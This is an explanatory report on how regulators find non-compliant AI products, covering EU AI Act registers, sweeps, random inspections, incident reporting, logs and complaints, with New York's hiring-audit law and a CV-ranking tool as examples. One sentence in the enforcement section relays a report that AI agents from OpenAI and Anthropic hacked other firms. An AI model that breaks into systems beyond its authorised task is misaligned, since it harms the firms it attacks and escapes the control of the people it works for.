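# How regulators detect non-compliant AI systems through monitoring and auditing

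## What regulators have to detect and what powers they have

Market surveillance means checking products that are already on sale or in use. Public authorities have long done this for toys, machinery and medical devices, and in the 2020s several governments began to extend it to artificial intelligence. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, attaches many duties to those it treats as high-risk, and places few requirements on the rest. To enforce such a law, an authority has to discover when a product breaks it, usually without having seen the product's code or met the people it affects.

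For example, a software company might sell employers a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters a ranked list. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in the text published online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that uses a hiring tool is its deployer. A bank that commissions a hiring tool, puts its own name on it and uses it on its own applicants is both provider and deployer. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks such products once they are on the market or in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* gives the current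 legal wording of all three terms.

### How a hiring tool can break the rules

The most clear-cut breach is using AI for a banned purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in the workplace. Suppose the hiring tool also scores video interviews, and the employer uses it on its own staff when they apply for promotion. If the software infers from their faces whether they are nervous or keen, the use is prohibited however accurate it is. An official can find the feature by reading the sales brochure if it is advertised there. But if the inference feeds into a score called "engagement" or "fit", the brochure may not mention it, and someone has to test what changes the score or obtain the design documents.

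Providers of high-risk systems must also draw up technical documentation to show that the product meets the requirements. An authority discovers that documentation is missing the first time it asks for it, but false documentation is much harder to detect. A test report with invented accuracy figures looks just like a genuine one, and an authority or anyone else can discover the false figures only by comparing them with the product's behaviour or the provider's internal test records.

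A provider can also put its product in the wrong risk class. The Act lets the provider of a system on the high-risk list avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. Under Article 6, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, such a provider must document its assessment before sale, register the system, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), shortened the register entry but kept the duty to register, on the ground that market surveillance needs it.

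Documents can reveal some misclassification. The legal definition of a product's intended purpose covers promotional material and sales statements as well as the technical file, so a provider contradicts itself in writing if it registers a clerical sorting aid but promises customers that it will pick their best candidates. Other cases depend on how people use the product. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a recruitment tool may be high-risk even where a human formally takes the decision, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. The provider's file will probably not show how an employer's recruiters use that output, such as whether they ever scroll past the first ten names.

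Poor performance shows only in a system's behaviour across many decisions. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each rejection has a plausible reason on its own, and no single applicant can see the gap, which appears when someone compares several hundred decisions or more. Even then, the authority needs a rule about how large a gap is too large. The European Parliament and Council name bias and poor accuracy among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, but they also acknowledge that the technical standards meant to make those requirements concrete are late.

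Finally, the product can change after its assessment. A change counts as a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The new version may look identical from the outside, leaving evidence of the change only in the provider's version history. Sometimes even that history doesn't show it. If the tool sends CVs to a large language model run by another company, that company can replace the model overnight, and the rankings may shift although the tool's provider has changed nothing.

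### Why checks before sale miss failures in use

The Act's main check before sale is the conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The provider of a hiring tool carries it out alone. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online text, prescribes "internal control", without an outside body, for every use on the high-risk list except biometrics. *Annex VI*, in DATUREX's online copy, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the arrangements for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

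An honest provider will find mistakes through internal control, but a careless one also assesses its own system, and an authority that later sees the result knows only that the provider was satisfied. The Commission can use secondary legislation to require outside assessment of hiring tools, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

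An independent assessor would catch more, but no assessor can observe a failure that does not exist yet. A provider may test its tool on applications for nursing jobs in one country and then sell it to a warehouse operator in another. The employer chooses the cut-off score. Recruiters who read every CV in the first month may stop doing so by the sixth, and applicants learn which phrases raise their scores. All of this happens after the check and affects who gets an interview.

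The rule on substantial modification covers only some of this. It applies to changes in the system, so a change in the applicants or in the recruiters' habits does not trigger a new assessment. A series of small, individually harmless updates may not trigger one either. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. To check whether such a system has changed only as planned, an authority needs both that description and data from the system in use. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting such data after release, which it calls post-market monitoring, but here too the provider is checking its own system.

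### Who enforces the Act in the EU

National market surveillance authorities are the default enforcers of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says they can monitor products remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In spring 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, three of them provisional. The list may have lagged behind decisions governments had already made. But in August 2026, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* still said that success depended on member states designating and funding their authorities properly.

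The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products. The Commission has exclusive powers over the companies that provide these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of these provisions, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

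The 2026 amendment, whose articles the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of some finished AI systems. It covers systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or another company in the same group, provides both the system and the model. It also covers systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. National authorities keep some systems even where one company makes both model and system:

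- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

Who supervises the hiring tool depends on who provides the tool and the model it runs on. If a small software firm builds it on a model licensed from OpenAI, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool running on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI for both. The national authority would still supervise the employers who use the tool, because the Office supervises a deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions that use AI.

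An authority can come across evidence that it has no power to act on. A labour inspector handling a complaint, for example, might find signs of a fault in a system that only the AI Office may investigate. The national authority can then send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers. A national authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can get that information through the Office. Public bodies that enforce equality law, which may be the first to hear of a biased hiring tool, can obtain documentation kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority. Inspectors' access powers determine how far they can take a case, and these powers differ in detail between the national and EU levels.

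### What authorities can enforce, and from when

The rules take effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment pushed the largest stage back.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties; enforcement of the bans; duties to disclose chatbots and AI-generated content |
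| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

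Until December 2027, no authority can use the Act to penalise the hiring tool's provider for a biased ranking, a missing technical file or a wrong classification. The Act's rules on classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late standards and the slow creation of the national authorities.

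An authority can act on less today. It can pursue the emotion-reading feature and, if the tool interviews applicants through a chatbot, a failure to tell them that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives a maximum fine for that failure of €15 million or 3% of global turnover. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, adds the AI literacy duty, which since the amendment requires measures to support staff's understanding of the AI they work with. Data protection and anti-discrimination law also apply to the tool, but other authorities enforce them.

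Many products will remain exempt from the Act's high-risk duties even after December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* contains the transitional rule, under which a high-risk system already on the market at the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date the first unit is sold applies to every later unit of the same type and model. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For the older products, an official will have to show that the design changed before raising any question of accuracy or paperwork, and the evidence is in the version history, which outsiders cannot see.

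The AI Office has begun enforcing the model rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office's powers took effect. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. These early cases involve prominent companies and public incidents, so it is hard to judge from them how well authorities will find an obscure hiring tool that nobody has complained about.

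### What authorities elsewhere can demand

The United States has no general federal AI statute, and much of the power lies with state attorneys general. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, the attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding that a developer or deployer provide a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance measures and known limits. California's frontier model law, also in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a safety framework, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Neither law creates a register of ordinary products such as hiring tools.

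China requires information earlier. Companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise the public must file the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must also explain the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work when officials inspect them. A ranking tool sold only to employers would probably fall outside the filing duty.

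South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in recruitment. If the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can require documents from companies that develop AI or offer products and services built with it, and send officials to their premises.

The United Kingdom relies on its existing regulators, each with powers set by its own statute. For a hiring tool, the most useful is the data protection regulator, which can compel an employer or software supplier that handles applicants' personal data to answer questions and submit to an audit. Because these powers apply only to the handling of personal data, they might not cover a company's role in the tool if it only supplied the underlying model and never handled applicants' data.

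## Finding the products on the market and choosing which to inspect

No authority has a complete list of the AI products in use on its territory. Officials can open a container of toys at a port, but a hiring tool runs on its provider's servers, and an employer can start using it an hour after a sales call. An authority therefore has to assemble its own list from registers, app stores, public contracts, company websites and surveys. Each of these sources misses some products, and nearly all of them miss companies that have decided the rules don't apply to them.

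### Public registers

The AI Act provides for a public EU database of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider must register a system that is on the high-risk list before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must also supply the instructions for use and its declaration that the system conforms to the Act. An official who finds a hiring tool in the database can contact its provider and compare the tool's behavior with both documents.

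The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will show much less than the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" that the European Commission promises on the front page of a trial version, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*. Only public bodies, and those acting for them, have to register their use of a system. An authority can therefore learn from the database that a CV-ranking tool exists, but not which private employers use it to reject applicants. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and only certain authorities can see the entries for some security uses.

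Providers who exempt themselves from the high-risk duties still have to register, so they are a partial exception to the general gap. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European Parliament and Council kept the requirement and removed only two items from the form. The entries will be useful to inspectors because they list the companies that have decided their own systems are exempt.

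A provider that does not accept that its product is on the high-risk list files nothing. It might describe a CV-ranking tool as workflow software, for example. Providers do not have to register older tools that the Act's transitional rule exempts.

The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. It is unclear when companies must start registering, because the amendment postponed the high-risk requirements but did not change the separate article on registration. On one reading, companies have had to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database isn't open. The trial version's list of systems in use, the European Commission's *Deployments*, has 22 entries, but these are probably test data, since one of the deployers is called "HRAIS DEPLOYER1".

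China decides which algorithms companies must register based on their influence on the public rather than a list of sensitive uses, so the internet regulator learns early about a popular video feed but probably never learns about a ranking tool sold only to employers. In both systems, companies initially decide for themselves whether they need to register.

### App stores, contracts and surveys

Searching app stores works best for finding products that are openly advertised for what they do. To enforce the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, an official can search for apps advertised as undressing people in photographs, and the listing will usually name a developer. But the ban also covers systems not meant to make such images, if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. If a general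 photo editor can produce them, its listing won't show this, so someone has to test the app. Software for businesses, including most hiring tools, is often not in app stores.

Public contracts cover some of that business software. A tender notice may name the supplier and describe what the product has to do, but it will not show purchases by private companies, free trials, or an AI feature that a supplier adds to a package the buyer already has. Public bodies may not know what they are using either. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, but it relies on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city counted a record number in March 2026, which could mean that agencies are using more tools or just reporting more of them.

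A survey of a whole sector can find purchases that leave no public record. For example, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Such a study can show which kinds of tool are common and help regulators decide where to look next. It is less useful for identifying a particular offender, since a non-compliant employer can leave the form blank or describe the tool as something else.

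### What a sweep of company websites found in New York

Regulators also carry out sweeps, in which they check many companies in one sector at about the same time. The best evidence on what a sweep of websites can find comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

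*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, leading providers of internships, and companies already known to have published an audit. Each student searched the websites and job listings of four employers as a determined applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The searches took at most about 310 hours in total, which a small authority could manage.

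The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. These rates are probably higher than the true rates for the kind of employer sampled, because the list included companies the researchers already knew had complied. The list also leaned towards professional jobs, so the results are little guide to warehouses or shops.

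It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study can't support that. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use the same software, and only one of them may have to publish an audit. The difference lies in how their recruiters use the scores, which is not visible on a website. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

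- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law's scope.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it back to limit its legal risk.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these cases are violations and some are not, but an investigator can't tell which from the website. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count only the employers that had complied, because nobody outside the companies knew how many employers the law covered.

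The employers' own answers support the same conclusion. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used hiring tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers in the city avoiding the tools altogether. Two of the 26 sent audit reports that the students had missed.

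The audits that employers did publish were nearly all favourable. They report impact ratios, which compare the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the most-selected group. A tool that shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. American regulators and courts have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not proof. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The interviews don't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a regulator who reads only published audits will get too favourable an impression of the market.

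### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement mostly waited for complaints, so the auditors called the city's 311 helpline as members of the public to test whether complaints would reach it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of their calls never did. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

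The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same public documents and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, and where the company had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these, so some may be lawful. The department had not used its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

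The choice of companies seems to me a bigger problem than the quality of the review.

The department took its 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so it checked only companies that had at least tried to comply. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak evidence of compliance because most test complaints did not reach the department and the review left out every employer that had not published an audit.

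The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It cited limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and it declined to research why it received so few or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no proactive powers of investigation, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be partly right, since an agency can read websites and follow up leads without the power to compel an employer to open its files. The Comptroller's staff found such leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer protection complaints.

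### Complaints, risk scores and random selection

Once an authority has a list of products, it has to decide where to send its few inspectors. Complaints are the easiest guide to use. They come from people who have seen the product in use, and they often concern harm that has already happened. But a rejected applicant usually can't tell that software ranked her low, let alone that it tends to rank women low. Complaints therefore tend to concern visible faults and well-known companies, and a tool whose bias nobody has noticed can go uninspected for years.

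An authority can instead give each product a risk score. It might add points if a tool affects many people, if its provider has exempted itself or broken the rules before, or if there have been incident reports and complaints. This directs inspectors to the products where a violation is most likely or would do most harm. But the score depends on what the authority already knows. If inspectors have always visited recruitment firms, their records will show many violations there, and using those records to score products will lead inspectors back to the same firms. Providers may also learn which product descriptions keep a score low.

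Random selection gives every product on the list the same chance of inspection, including those from companies that have never attracted attention. It is expensive because, if 5% of products break the rules, about 19 out of 20 inspections will find no violation.

Authorities can combine these methods. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which coordinates much of the country's AI supervision, checks samples of products and takes complaints into account when it plans inspections, according to its *Market surveillance*. Some laws also set a minimum amount of checking, as EU law does for cars.

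### Why some inspections have to be random

Suppose an authority screens 1,000 hiring tools with an automated check of their websites and documents, and 50 of the tools (5%) break the rules. The check has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the violators, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of the compliant tools. It flags 40 of the 50 violators and misses the other ten. It also flags 95 of the 950 compliant tools, so only 40 of the 135 flagged tools, or about 30%, are violators.

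This is still a great help to the inspectors. With time for 100 inspections, they would find about 30 violators among the flagged tools and about five in a random selection from the whole market. But a flag is far from proof, and its value depends heavily on how common violations are:

| True violation rate | Tools flagged | Real violators among them | Share of flags that are right | Violators missed |
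|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 |
| 20% | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 |

A cautious screen can produce many false leads. When the researchers told the Cornell students to record anything that might be relevant, only 31% of the possible audit reports they recorded were actual audit reports.

An authority that makes its check stricter will miss fewer non-compliant systems but wrongly flag more compliant ones. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose automated checks that developers would run throughout a product's life, and they consider passing a non-compliant system the worse mistake. An authority with three inspectors may have to accept more of those mistakes, because it can't follow up hundreds of flags. Marino and Lane also warn that results go out of date when a system changes, so a tool that passed in March may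 need screening again after an update in April.

The authority in the example does not know that the true rate is 5%. If it inspects only flagged tools, it will find violations in 30% of them, but it cannot assume that the same rate applies to the whole market. It could calculate the true rate from the 135 flags if it knew how often the check makes each kind of error, but to learn that it has to inspect some of the 865 tools that passed. Inspecting only tools that draw complaints has the same limitation. If an authority finds twice as many violations this year as last year, compliance may have worsened, or the authority may have become better at choosing targets. Inspecting a random sample in the same way each year can distinguish between these explanations.

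A small sample may contain no violations even when many products on the market are non-compliant. If 5% of all products were non-compliant, the chance of finding no violations in 60 randomly chosen products would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. Inspectors who get that result can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 5%, which still allows for about 50 non-compliant products in a market of 1,000. Dividing three by the number of clean inspections gives a good estimate of this upper limit, so an authority that wants to lower it to 1% needs about 300 clean inspections.

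The calculation assumes that inspections catch every violation. If inspectors miss one violation in five, the violation rate could be as high as about 6% even after 60 clean inspections. The calculation also assumes that the authority samples from the whole market. If it inspects only registered tools, it learns nothing about tools whose providers never registered. New York's review of 32 published audits had the same limitation, because it left out employers that had published none.

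If the authority in the example moved 60 of its 100 inspections from flagged tools to a random sample, it would expect to find about 15 fewer violators that year. But it would learn roughly how large the problem is and whether its screening works.

### When the risk of detection deters

The prospect of an inspection may also persuade companies that are never inspected to comply. In the simplest economic account, a company obeys a rule if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than what it would gain by breaking the rule. If a violation saves a company $50,000 and the penalty is $500,000, the chance of detection has to be above 10% to deter it.

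New York's law shows how small the expected penalty can be. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* converts into a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Suppose the city inspected one employer in ten each year, and its reviewers recognised one violation in 17, roughly the ratio between their count and the Comptroller's. An employer in breach would then face a 0.6% chance of detection and an expected fine of about $3,200. Compliance could cost far more, because an employer that publishes an unfavourable audit gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants who might sue, and the resulting claims can exceed the city's largest fine. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that not publishing is safer.

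The condition doesn't fully describe how companies behave. An employer that has never heard of the law doesn't weigh the penalty, and neither does a provider that sincerely believes its tool is fair. Companies rarely know their chance of detection and may overestimate it, especially after a well-publicised case. The size of the penalty is also uncertain. New York's law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant, and a small firm may be unable to pay a large fine.

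Raising the fine can also make evidence harder to get. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) mathematically model a provider that decides how open to be to outside checks and how much to spend on preventing harm. In their model, greater openness makes a penalty more likely, so the provider is only as open as its customers insist. Customers who would find it hard to switch products have little reason to monitor the one they have, which further lowers the chance of detection.

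In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 37% when switching is hard and there are no independent audits. It falls to 27% when switching becomes easier, and to zero when the authority also adds strong independent audits. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. They also recommend making providers liable for harmful outcomes, because liability does not depend on records the provider controls. For a hiring tool, though, someone would still have to notice that qualified women were missing from the shortlists.

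## Collecting reports, logs and complaints from products in use

An inspection shows how a product behaves over a few days. For the rest of the year, an authority depends on what other people tell it and on companies' records. Providers have to report serious incidents. Applicants, employees, business customers and journalists may report other problems, but each sees only part of a product's use, and most have some reason not to report what they see.

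### Serious-incident reports

Article 73 of the AI Act, in the text of the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
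- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The provider must report as soon as it finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit depends on what happened:

| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
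| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states, so a biased hiring tool on sale across the EU could fall under the two-day limit. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, and must warn the authority before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes editing log files, overwriting training data and switching off monitoring tools among these changes. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, and it must also notify the Commission. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the Office instead.

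The draft guidance says that a recruitment system can cause a serious incident by discarding qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, even if the employer makes the final choice. But it limits reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights "on a large scale", without giving a numerical threshold. A provider that finds its system wrongly ranked 40 women low at one employer could argue that it doesn't have to report this.

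The deadlines also run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. If a hiring tool starts ranking women low in January and its provider first compares men's and women's scores in October, a report in mid-October is on time. A provider that never makes the comparison may never learn of an incident to report. The employer might notice the problem first. Article 26 requires deployers to inform both the provider and the authority, but an employer that does so also gives rejected applicants grounds to sue.

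It is unclear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 applies to anyone yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73 and for the monitoring duty in Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, therefore treats both duties as having applied to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, since that date. However, the rules that make those products high-risk start only in August 2028, and the European Parliament and Council generally exempted older systems unless their design changes significantly. An authority that tried today to penalise a provider for failing to report would probably lose.

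Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office can already enforce this duty. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Companies and lawyers are still working out which incidents must be reported. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI reported an incident the Act may not have covered. But in September, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the company filed no formal report on another, the "RubyGems" security incident. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the law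 is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### Monitoring data and logs that companies keep

Most faults never become serious incidents, and the evidence of them stays with the company. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and where relevant the analysis must cover the system's interactions with other AI systems. The provider writes a monitoring plan and keeps it with the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months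 before the high-risk duties start for hiring tools.

Article 72 does not require providers to send their monitoring data to an authority. Officials have to ask for it, and they then receive whatever measurements the provider chose to make. A provider of a hiring tool might measure how quickly the tool reads a CV and how satisfied recruiters are, but not whom it rejects. If employers won't share their hiring decisions, the provider may not be able to measure much else. The Act lets deployers supply data, but Article 72 does not itself require them to.

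Logs are records that software writes automatically as it runs, such as the time it scored a job application, the score, and any error. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. The provider of a hiring tool largely decides what to record.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is a short time for faults that emerge slowly. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in January, she hears in June that several other women had the same experience, and an equality body takes up the case in September. The employer may lawfully have deleted the January logs in July. The AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain data, but this doesn't help if the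 company has already deleted it.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and business customers

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain under Article 85. The complainant doesn't need a professional connection to the company, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Complaints about most hiring tools belong with a national authority. The AI Office takes complaints about the systems it supervises through an online form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which asks for the country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. The Office promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints through the form, which may deter an employee whose own employer used an AI system to deny her a promotion. If a complaint belongs elsewhere, the Office can pass it to a national authority with the complainant's consent.

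A complaint usually describes one person's experience, with details such as a date, a job title, a rejection email and perhaps a screenshot. People can complain within hours if a chatbot says something shocking, but a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software was involved may never complain. Complaints rarely include the software version, because the applicant can't see it. An authority can work out the version from the date if the provider has kept a version history.

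Employees can supply evidence that outsiders lack, such as internal test results or an email in which a manager decides not to compare men's and women's scores. The AI Office opened a reporting channel for them at the end of November 2025. Contractors, shareholders and board members can also use it, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. It covers providers of general-purpose models and of the systems that the Office supervises. An engineer at a small firm whose product runs on another company's model could therefore use it to report the model's provider, but she would have to report her own employer elsewhere.

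Whistleblowers may wait until they have left the company or found another job. Anonymity gives them little protection if only three people saw a test result. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, EU law against retaliation has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. People who used the EU's whistleblower tool therefore lacked that protection for its first eight months.

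The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a third channel, for companies that build products on another company's model. A firm whose hiring tool runs on a licensed model may be the first to notice that a change in the model has shifted the tool's rankings. The firm can complain if the model's provider has failed to supply the documentation that the Act requires, though the change is not in itself an infringement. It has to explain why it qualifies to complain, give reasons and sign the form. A small firm may hesitate because its whole product depends on the provider.

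### Press reports and data from users

A good journalistic investigation can give an authority a named product, people willing to talk and sometimes internal documents. But journalists wait until they have a story they can defend, so they often publish months after the harm. They also leave out details that would expose a source, and they write more about famous companies than about lesser-known ones, such as a supplier of hiring software to warehouses.

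Users can also donate data. Volunteers might install a browser extension that records what a service shows them, or use data protection law to ask a company for the information it holds about them. The company normally has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex. If 300 rejected applicants obtained their scores from an employer and gave them to an equality body, the body could compare the men's scores with the women's.

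Applicants who already suspect discrimination are more likely to donate their data, so a gap among donors may be larger than the gap among all applicants. Some applicants won't want to hand over a CV and a salary history, and a company may withhold the scores by claiming that they reveal a trade secret.

### What useful telemetry would contain

Telemetry is data that a product records about its own operation. To make use of the complaints it receives, an authority would want at least the following for a hiring tool:

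| Data | What it would tell an authority |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings, including the cut-off score | Whether two complaints concern the same product in practice |
| Date of every change | Whether a fall in women's scores began with an update |
| Number of applications scored | How common a problem is, compared with how often people use the tool |
| Error rate | How often the tool misreads a CV or gives a score that someone later corrects |
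| Refusal rate | How often it returns no score, and for which kinds of application |
| Human overrides | How often recruiters reject a high-ranked candidate or advance a low-ranked one |
| Results by sex, age and other affected groups | Whether the tool selects one group less often |

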